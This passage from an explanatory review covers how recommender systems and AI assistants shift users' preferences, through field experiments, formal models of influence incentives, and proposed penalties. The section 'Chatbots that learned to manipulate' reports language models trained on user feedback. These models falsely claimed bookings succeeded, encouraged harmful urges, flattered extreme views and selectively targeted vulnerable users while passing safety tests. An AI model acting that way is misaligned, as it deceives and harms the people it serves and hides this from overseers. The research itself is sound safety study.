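Experiments can help show which of these rules describes real people, which models alone can't do. When researchers change the feed for randomly chosen users, the remaining users serve as the inaction baseline. Some researchers have measured political attitudes, others what people chose to watch or play, and others ratings. These measures don't always change together, and no experiment described here lasted longer than six months.

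### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In the "For you" tab, an algorithm reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to stay on one of the two tabs, picked at random, for about seven weeks that summer. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of both starting and stopping use of the algorithm.

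At the end, 4,965 people completed a survey. They ranked policy areas by priority, which is a stated preference in the strict sense, and gave their opinions on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The researchers also checked which accounts 2,387 of the respondents followed. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

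| Measure | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Switching it off moved people 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

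About three times as many people took part in the switching-off half of the experiment as in the switching-on half, so a small sample does not explain the lack of an effect from switching off. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, so switching off undid less than a quarter of the effect of switching on.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much warmer they felt towards one party than the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that both are too rigid to change in a few weeks. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

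To find out what the algorithm promoted, the researchers collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%) and a smaller share from news organisations (11.3% versus 26.7%).

Gauthier and colleagues think the effects are lopsided because of the accounts people follow. People who switched the algorithm on came across conservative activists and started following them. As a result, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Going back to the "Following" tab would therefore not have restored their old feed. Long-standing users of the algorithm presumably followed such accounts already, and they kept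 following them after switching it off.

This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it directly, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it on had chosen the chronological feed, which was not the default. They were slightly older, more educated and more frequent users of X than the others. Adjusting for such characteristics did not change the results, but the two groups could still differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as how much control they want over what they read.

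The opinions themselves may also last, since someone persuaded by a post need not change their mind back when the posts stop, whatever accounts they follow. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could run a longer experiment in which they switch the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off, and remove the newly followed accounts for a random half of the participants. If only that half returned to their old opinions, the followed accounts would be the cause.

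### Why Facebook and YouTube users barely changed

Earlier experiments had found no effect on political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a sample of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge, dislike of the other party and polarisation on issues did not change significantly.

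A related experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third over three months. The reduction had no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims.

These findings conflict less with the X experiment than they seem to. Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people who already use Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm switch it off, and switching it off had no effect on X either. Switching the algorithm on did have an effect on X, but it didn't change polarisation, so a survey that measured only polarisation would have missed the effect there too.

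The platforms and dates also differ. The Facebook and Instagram experiments took place during a presidential campaign, when people were hearing about politics from many other sources. X's algorithm favoured conservative content for users of both parties, which another company's algorithm may not do. These differences could matter, but they can't explain why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects on X, since both happened on the same platform in the same weeks. A clearer comparison would require an experiment that switches the algorithm on for Facebook users who have never had it.

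Experiments in which people leave a platform provide some indirect support for the explanation based on followed accounts. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses those accounts' posts as well as the algorithm's suggestions. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivation reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

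None of these comparisons can detect an effect that reaches everyone. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and users with a chronological feed will see those posts too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this objection to the Facebook and Instagram results. In the paper's own experiment, Twitter users reported how each post made them feel about their political allies and opponents. Posts picked by the algorithm made them feel better about their own side and worse about the other than posts from a chronological feed did. But these reactions to single posts may not have lasted.

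Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, studied video recommendations on a website they built to look like YouTube. In three of their four experiments, people watched an opening video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some people got a balanced menu of two videos from each side, while others got a slanted menu of three from the side they had just watched and one from the other. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and people reported their attitudes about a week before the session and immediately after it.

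The slanted menu increased the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and reduced it among conservatives' choices by 12. People choosing at random from the slanted menu would also have shifted by about 12 points, so these changes don't mean that people's tastes had changed. With either menu, people chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict.

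Attitudes hardly changed. In one of the three experiments, the slanted menu made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video moved by 0.05. Nearly all the other effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero. In a fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or didn't, and the researchers again found no substantial effect. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

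The slanted menu was a weak treatment, however. Over four choices, a shift of 6 to 12 points is a quarter to half of one video per person. The opening video, assigned to moderates at random, affected their attitudes more than the menu did. So the videos could persuade people, but the two menus did not lead to very different viewing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small, vulnerable group. The X researchers also think the algorithm had its lasting effect through users' growing lists of followed accounts, which Liu's participants did not have.

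### Sleep reminders that kept people awake

Changing a feed can also change what the system learns about its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in 2022, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. It raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, and stopped the extra promotion for each user after one reminder.

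The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use was 2.18% higher. If the whole difference came from the extra people who received a reminder, their late-night use nearly doubled.

Late-night use was still between 3.6% and 6.9% higher during the eight weeks after the campaign, while the difference in total use disappeared after about six weeks. The researchers measured behaviour and did not ask whether people wanted to stay up.

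Luo and colleagues think the campaign helped the system detect a taste that users already had. If the system underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos, it rarely shows them any, so it collects little evidence that would correct the mistake. The reminders provided that evidence by getting people to react to a celebrity video. The system then updated its estimate of their tastes and recommended more videos they liked, even after the promotion ended.

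In their mathematical model, a user has a fixed taste θ for this kind of content and the system shows a share λ of it. The quality of the match is:

1 − (θ − λ)²

In one example, the user's taste θ is 0.9, but the system estimates it at 0.5 and sets the share to 0.5. The match is then 1 − (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.84. If the system raises the share to 0.85, the match rises to 0.9975 and the user watches more. Because the model holds θ constant, it can't represent a user who acquires a new taste, so evidence that the taste already existed has to come from the data.

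As the researchers expected, the feed recommended more from categories that people who like celebrity videos also tend to watch, such as games, anime and sport, and less from others, such as books and cars. Users also became more likely to play recommended videos in almost every category. If the reminders had worked only as advertisements for celebrities, this increase should have been larger in celebrity-related categories, but there was no clear sign that it was. Use of live streams, which the experiment's feed did not control, stayed the same.

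The researchers also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system's predictions about them would be least certain. In line with this, celebrity content's share of the feed rose by an estimated 1.1% and 1.7% in the two moderate groups and by no more than 0.6% in the others. But none of the differences between groups is statistically significant.

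Most of these findings would look the same if people had acquired a new taste. A system that learns from viewing will recommend more games both to someone who has just started to enjoy them and to someone who always did. Luo and colleagues argue that a habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of categories. But people could have formed a habit of scrolling late at night while the system was adjusting their feeds. The system also accounts for the time of day, so some of the change in the mix may reflect what it shows people at 3 a.m.

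The fading effect is another reason for doubt. If the system had correctly learned a fixed taste, the benefit should have lasted, unless the system gradually learned the same thing about the other users. A habit that weakens over time would explain the fading without that extra assumption. The recorded changes to the feed were also small. Celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.06% during the campaign, or to roughly 2.2% among the extra people who received a reminder. The researchers suggest the system also got better at choosing videos within each category, but they infer this from the higher rate of plays.

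One clip of less than thirty seconds is unlikely to give anyone a new taste for games or anime, so an existing taste more plausibly explains how the increase began. The data don't rule out that weeks of late-night viewing then created a new taste or habit. The platform could test this by choosing a random half of the affected users and restoring the profiles it used to have for them. An immediate return to normal viewing would show that the change was in the recommendation system, while continued late-night viewing would show that at least some of it was in the users.

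### Recommendations as information

A recommendation can also change what people choose by giving them information. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested this on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't stream them. For six months, they recorded which films more than 1,000 users watched and how good those users expected other films to be.

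For each user, the researchers took the 750 films that the system rated highest and divided them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group. For films in the second, the researchers only asked users what they expected, which brought the films to their attention without recommending them. They did neither for the third group, and users watched 1.2% of those films. Asking about a film raised that share by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised it by 1.8. Most of the effect of a recommendation therefore came from something other than reminding people that the film existed.

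When people were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the system's prediction. Recommendations also made them more likely to open the film's details page. The change in expectations suggests that these users had learned something about the options, as Hanna did when she heard who produced the clips. Their underlying taste in films need not have changed. Whether the recommendation made them better informed depends on whether the prediction was right.

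### Podcasts and variety

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues) analysed two weeks of listening by 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. All of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts called "Podcasts to Try". Some got podcasts picked to suit their taste in music, and the rest got the ten most popular among people of their age group, gender and country.

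Personal recommendations increased the number of podcasts played per user by 29%, entirely because more people tried podcasts. Among people who would have listened whether or not their shelf was personalised, personal recommendations reduced the variety of categories each person played by about 11%. Listeners also became less like each other, so the total variety didn't shrink.

Some of the lost variety may come from how podcasts are labelled. A podcast can carry several category tags, so someone who plays one podcast with four tags counts as having more varied tastes than someone who plays one podcast with one tag. The researchers could not tell how much of the difference this explains.

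People with personal recommendations also played 10% more podcasts from parts of the app outside the shelf, such as the search page. This could mean that they had started to look for different things. But the differences quickly shrank once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Two weeks of recommendations had not produced a detectable lasting change in taste.

This differs from the short-video experiment, where the increase lasted for weeks. One possible reason is that Holtz and colleagues tested lists that Spotify had drawn up in advance and did not update, while the video platform kept updating its recommendations based on what people watched. The shelf also disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so users had little chance to form a habit. Stored choices, such as follows, can't fully explain lasting effects, because Spotify users also followed more podcasts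 and the effects still faded.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Developers often use people's ratings to judge recommendations, which works only if seeing the system's prediction doesn't affect the rating. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers secretly raised or lowered the predicted rating that people saw. For each star the researchers added or removed, people's own ratings moved by about 0.35 stars in the same direction, on a scale from one to five. This happened with films, television programmes, songs and jokes.

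Suppose Hanna would give a film 3 stars if she saw no prediction, but the system predicts 4. At that rate, she will give it 3.35. The developer will record an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1, so the system will look more accurate than it is. If the system then trains on her rating, it will also learn from data that its own mistake has inflated.

The effect occurred even when people had only just watched the programme they were rating, so using the prediction to make up for an inexact memory of how much they liked it is probably not the whole explanation. In experiments where people heard songs and then said what they were willing to pay for them, raising the predicted rating by one star increased the price by almost 20%.

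A predicted rating could help someone judge whether they will like a song, unlike the social security numbers in the keyboard experiment. It is less obvious why the rating should matter after they have heard the song. Average ratings from other users had about the same effect as personalised predictions, and showing both had no more effect than showing one.

Most of these experiments measured ratings or prices immediately. Adomavicius and colleagues found little research on whether the effect lasts even a day. It is therefore unclear whether people came to like the item more or just rated it higher, but the developer gets a biased rating in both cases.

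Changing how the predicted rating is displayed helps only a little. Researchers tried seven designs, and showing the rating as a graphic instead of a number reduced the bias, but no design removed it. Lists of recommended items without predicted ratings had no detectable effect on people's own ratings. A developer could therefore leave out the predicted ratings, but users would lose information that might help them choose.

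## Why an optimiser can gain by changing its user

When a wrong prediction pulls Hanna's rating towards it, the system looks more accurate than it is. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the general problem. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Developers usually intend only the first.

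The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that an optimiser can gain by changing its user. Some tastes also benefit a platform more than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a platform may have more content for one taste than for another, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

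Suppose Hanna clicks on half the items in her mixed feed. If the system showed her only outrage clips, she would click on just 20% of the first ten, but by then she would have acquired a taste for them and would click on 80% of the rest. The system would lose three clicks over the first ten items and gain 0.3 clicks on each later one, so it would break even after twenty items. A system that plans ahead can accept the early loss to change Hanna's taste and get more clicks later. A system that counts only the next click would never make the switch, so the short-sighted recommenders in the earlier models changed people's tastes only by accident.

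The system can find this strategy without an explicit model of her tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other recognised friends in the photographs. Their records are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The students' interests therefore affect how many clicks the system gets, even though it never observes those interests, and its recommendations can change them. If the system learns by trial and error which sequences of recommendations lead to many clicks, some of those sequences may work by changing what people are interested in. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering".

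### A decision process in which the user changes

Researchers usually describe a system that learns from rewards with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state and the system receives a reward. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues extended this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process by adding the changing cognitive state θ. It has five parts:

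- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the actions available to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after action a
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step

The same step can earn different rewards depending on θ, so someone has to decide which version of the person should do the judging. When a recommender system learns by reinforcement, each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Over an optimisation horizon of H steps, the system therefore maximises

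R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

and its actions affect both the steps and the θ that judges them. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. They also examine seven other objectives, which differ in whose judgment they count.

To define influence, they compare the system's policy π (its rule for choosing actions) with an inaction policy π₀. The system influences the person if the two policies lead to different probabilities for how the person's cognitive state develops:

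P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best for it influences the person in this sense. Side effects count, although some earlier definitions include only changes that help to produce the reward. If the most profitable feed happens to change Hanna's tastes, there is an influence incentive even if the change itself earns the platform nothing. The influence need not be bad, since a good tutor changes people too. Inaction is hard to define for a news feed, which has to show something. Carroll and colleagues had to choose a default for one of their examples and concede that the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

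Their main example is a man called Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. In his original state he hates this, and the first push earns −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further push at +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original state. Doing nothing earns 0, and T pushes in a row earn

−100 + 100(T − 1) = 100(T − 2)

One push loses 100, two break even and three gain 100. With a horizon of two steps, doing nothing is still among the best policies, so there is no influence incentive. With a horizon of three or more steps, every best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

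Even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off assumes that a point from the later Bob is worth as much as a point from the earlier one. The earlier Bob could be allowed to object more strongly than −100 when the horizon is longer, so that his objection always outweighs the later ratings. But then the later Bob could raise his ratings in response, and Carroll and colleagues see no point at which this escalation would stop.

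Another of their examples doesn't depend on the two versions of the person disagreeing. The person's rewards are:

| Cognitive state | System does nothing | System influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced | 25 | 20 |

In both states, the person would rather the system did nothing. But in the influenced state they score everything 20 points higher, and they stay in it only as long as the system keeps influencing them. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50. Influencing them for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The whole gain comes from making the person give higher scores.

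### Long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that some influence which doesn't pay at first will always pay over a long enough horizon. Their theorem covers a person with two cognitive states, original and influenced, who can't return to the original state after leaving it. The number of possible situations is finite, and each action has a certain outcome. Let r₀ be the highest average reward per step that the system can earn in the long run without ever influencing the person, and let r₁ be an average that it can earn after influencing them. If

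r₁ − r₀ > ε for some ε > 0

then for every sufficiently large H, every policy that maximises the real-time reward over H steps influences the person.

The proof relies on the loss from the change being fixed while the benefit keeps growing. If the platform loses 100 clicks by changing Hanna and then gains one extra click per hundred items, it recovers the loss after about 10,000 items, or fifty days for someone who scrolls past 200 items a day. The theorem sets no minimum gain, so a tiny advantage is enough if the horizon is long.

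The theorem describes the best possible policies, which training may not find. Real people are also less predictable than the theorem assumes, and some change back. Bob is one of them, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, although the arithmetic is similar. If Hanna's old tastes return whenever the clips stop, the platform has to keep suppressing them, and the change may never be worthwhile.

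Influencing a person sometimes increases total reward only over medium horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructions, the system receives a reward of 1 per step for doing nothing. If it influences the person, it receives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward eventually falling below zero. The system can't stop once it has started. This resembles a craze that is hard to start and later becomes annoying.

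| Horizon | Total from doing nothing | Total from influencing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 |

A developer who checked for an incentive at 5 steps and again at 20 would miss it both times.

### Why short horizons are no cure

The theorem seems to imply that systems should look only one step ahead. Such a system would leave Bob alone as long as he started in his original state, but it could never carry out a plan that needed several steps.

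Clickbait shows the problem with planning only one step ahead. Suppose that while Hanna trusts her feed, the system scores 5 for showing her a report and 8 for a misleading headline. After one misleading headline she loses her trust, and every later item scores 2. A system that plans one step ahead shows the headline, because 8 is more than 5. A system that plans two steps ahead shows the report first, because a report followed by the headline scores 13, while starting with the headline scores 10. If it makes a new two-step plan after every item, it keeps postponing the headline and never shows it. Over 100 items it scores 500, while the one-step system scores 8 + 99 × 2 = 206.

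These numbers are invented, but the structure comes from Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They also warn that a horizon long enough for a system to learn that clickbait reduces later clicks may be long enough for it to learn that habit-forming content increases them. To choose a safe horizon, a developer would need to know how quickly each kind of influence increases clicks and how quickly any harm reduces them, though some harm may never affect clicks at all.

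A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. The watch time that follows a video depends on what the system recommends next, even though choosing one video at a time looks short-sighted. Each time the developers retrain the system, its predictions take account of its latest behaviour, and its choices improve on that behaviour. Carroll and colleagues show that, with sufficiently accurate predictions, repeating this leads to the same policy as long-term planning.

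Krueger and colleagues found another way that systems can acquire long-term incentives. They trained several short-sighted systems side by side, and at regular intervals replaced the worst-performing fifth with modified copies of the best. This method, called population-based training, favours whatever improved a system's results over the whole interval, including any useful changes it caused in its surroundings. To test for long-term incentives, the researchers had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward now and raises it on the next move, so an agent that counts only the present should always defect. Adding population-based training often produced agents that cooperated. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, also produced cooperating agents in some cases, even though the researchers had set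 it to ignore future rewards.

### Experiments with simulated recommenders

The early experiments used small recommenders and simulated users. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who got good recommendations came back more often. Population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further than ordinary training did. Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning to recommend political content. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, so that later ones matching their new views would succeed more reliably.

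In all of these simulations, the researchers assumed that recommendations change tastes, and in some they also made certain tastes more profitable. The results show that ordinary learning algorithms can find and exploit an incentive to influence users when there is one, but not how often real platforms create one or whether real users change enough to make influencing them worthwhile. The live experiments in the previous section don't settle these questions either, because they mostly measured the effects of existing feeds, not whether an algorithm had learned to cause those effects.

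### Chatbots that learned to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies the same question in language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated ones and away from the lowest-rated ones, and then repeated the process with the new version.

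| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about an urge, such as drug use | Support for the urge | To encourage it, even with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the fault | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
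| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Only some of this is evidence that a system can gain by changing its user. A chatbot that praises a user's urge or political views is exploiting a preference the user already has. The third situation is closer to the theory, because the chatbot's first reply affects whether the user tries the harmful thing, and a user who has tried it gives higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. Discouraging the trip is similar, because a user who no longer wants to go to New York won't mind that the booking failed. But Williams and colleagues admit that the third situation is unrealistic, since the simulated users always had a good experience in the short term.

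The most worrying result is that the chatbot learned to single out the users it could manipulate. In the conversations about urges, only some users were set up to reward harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, that information suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such hints. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, this chatbot scored no worse than the original model. An average over all users would also hide the problem, because most of them received appropriate advice.

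Neither of two safeguards reliably prevented the harmful behaviour. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as three quarters of the data, hardly reduced it but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of them instead, which the filter was worse at recognising. In other tasks, the filter removed the blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

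When the researchers let the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They are cautious about treating this justification as the real cause of the answer. A developer who looked only for stated bad intentions would have missed most cases.

These experiments leave the theorem's prediction about long horizons untested. Most conversations had one or two steps, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

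The experiments also involved no real users. Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human judgments led models to mislead the judges about whether answers were correct. ChatGPT's April 2025 update showed that ratings from real users can make a model more flattering, though flattery can win ratings without changing what anyone wants. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained models on the reactions of simulated audiences, suggests that real audiences might be harder to exploit because they have outside knowledge and can punish invented claims. That would protect users better against a false booking confirmation than against encouragement they want to hear.

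Personalisation could make targeting easier. Paid annotators are relatively hard to target because the model usually has no information about them. An assistant that remembers its user has much more to go on. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalised models but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's wishes towards its own objectives and then appears to be serving those wishes. The warning is an argument about what could happen, not an experimental finding.

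### Removing the reward for changing people

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each learning system to a different group of users at every step, so that it never benefits from changes it has caused. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in their recommender simulation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later ran a similar simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They found that swapping users reduced drift at first by slowing learning. Eventually, though, it made the recommendations more accurate, which showed users the same topics more often and made their tastes drift further.

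Farquhar and colleagues' own remedy is to change what the system counts as a gain. An action can increase reward directly, or it can change the person in a way that increases reward later. Their path-specific objective leaves out the second route:

value of action a = expected reward if the system takes a, but the person develops as they would have after a default action

They illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and a shortcut earns 10, but someone is blocking the shortcut, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary optimiser pushes them. An agent with the new objective values the shortcut as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the shortcut. The objective removes the reward for moving the person but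 doesn't make the agent keep them where they are.

If the system judges every push by Bob's original state, T pushes score −100T, so it leaves him alone. But the same method can fail with clickbait. If the objective ignores changes in Hanna's trust, the misleading headline always scores higher than the report, by 8 to 5. Carroll and colleagues (2024) find this failure in objectives of this type. A designer can avoid it by making the objective count changes in trust but not in taste. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar choice in their simulation, where the recommender could gain from users' loyalty but not from changes in their preferences. The designer then has to decide which changes in a person the system may gain from, and trust and taste may be hard to separate.

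The method also requires a causal model of how Hanna's tastes would have developed under the default. Experiments alone can't supply that model beyond a single step, because the calculation combines the feed she gets with the tastes she would have had under a different feed, and nobody can observe her in both histories. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, assuming a rule for how tastes normally change, or assuming her tastes stay as they are now.

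In the recommender simulation, all three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always became more interested in what they saw. The remedy works only if people are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that they are unlikely to be harmed by a system that isn't aiming to change them. In their counterexample, the content that best fits someone's current views also radicalises them, so a system would radicalise them just by matching their interests.

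### Penalising predicted changes

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose a way to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone uses it. They train a model on records of the lists users saw and the items they chose. The model infers the preferences that would best explain the next choice. To test a new recommender, the developer has it generate a list, uses the model to simulate the user's choice, and repeats these steps to see how the simulated user's preferences change.

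The developer then compares the result with "safe shifts", which are changes that seem unlikely to be harmful. One is no change at all, which leaves the user with her initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur under random recommendations, which the researchers use to approximate having no recommender. They train the new system to choose items that the user would value under her actual preferences at the time, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had under random recommendations, giving all three equal weight.

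The test used simulated users whose choices were more predictable, and therefore more profitable, if they had certain tastes. The table shows the average total value of the chosen items.

| Preferences used to value the items | Short-sighted | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
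| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The system that planned ahead got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but users would have valued the items it recommended at about zero under their initial preferences. The penalty reversed this. As expected, the penalised system has the highest sum, because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. The loss of engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight, but it is 30% compared with the long-horizon system without a penalty, and a commercial platform would be unlikely to accept that loss voluntarily.

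Those results came from training on the simulated users themselves. When the researchers trained on their learned model of the users instead, the penalised system still did much better, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than double its true value, so a developer who relied on the model would have chosen the better system but underestimated how bad the other one was.

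To use this method, a developer has to know how preferences lead to choices. The researchers mostly assumed this knowledge, though moderate mistakes did little harm in their tests. The developer also needs data from varied recommenders, because a model trained only on Hanna's behaviour with one kind of feed may predict badly how another would affect her. The baselines are also questionable. Random recommendations can change tastes, as they did in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation. And if a feed introduces Hanna to astronomy and she comes to love it, the method will penalise the feed, because she would not have valued astronomy under either baseline.

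A more recent proposal, in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), allows limited influence. It compares the user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, and sets separate limits on how far the system may shift them in a single step and in total over time. Hanna could still discover astronomy, but the feed could not drastically change her preferences in a week. The developer still has to choose a baseline, a way to measure distance between preferences, and how much influence to allow.

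Comparing expected preferences can also miss large changes. The earlier feed that picked each item at random in proportion to current taste eventually split its users between two topics without changing anyone's expected taste. If the baseline also leaves expected taste unchanged, the measured shift is zero and the system stays within any budget. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition would detect the influence because it compares the probabilities of all the ways a person's preferences could develop, not just their average.

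## How conversations with AI assistants shift preferences

The chatbots described in the previous section learned to manipulate simulated users. Recent randomised trials have tested how conversations with AI affect real people. The researchers mostly set the assistant's behaviour in advance, so these trials can't show what behaviour training would produce.

Conversations with an AI assistant may change a person's beliefs, values, or wish to use AI, and evidence of one change is weak evidence of the others. Suppose Hanna spends her evenings asking an assistant whether to take a better-paid job in another city. She may come to believe something new about the job, start to care more about her career and less about living near her friends, or come to prefer talking to the assistant over ringing her sister.

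### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting things they like less and less, as in some addictions. A rating after a conversation mostly measures liking, so it can miss a growing urge to come back.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this split in 2,028 British adults. The study used five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, made by adding or subtracting set amounts of a pattern in its internal activity. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four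 weeks, about either personal matters or government policy.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | No clear change |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
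| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only before and after |

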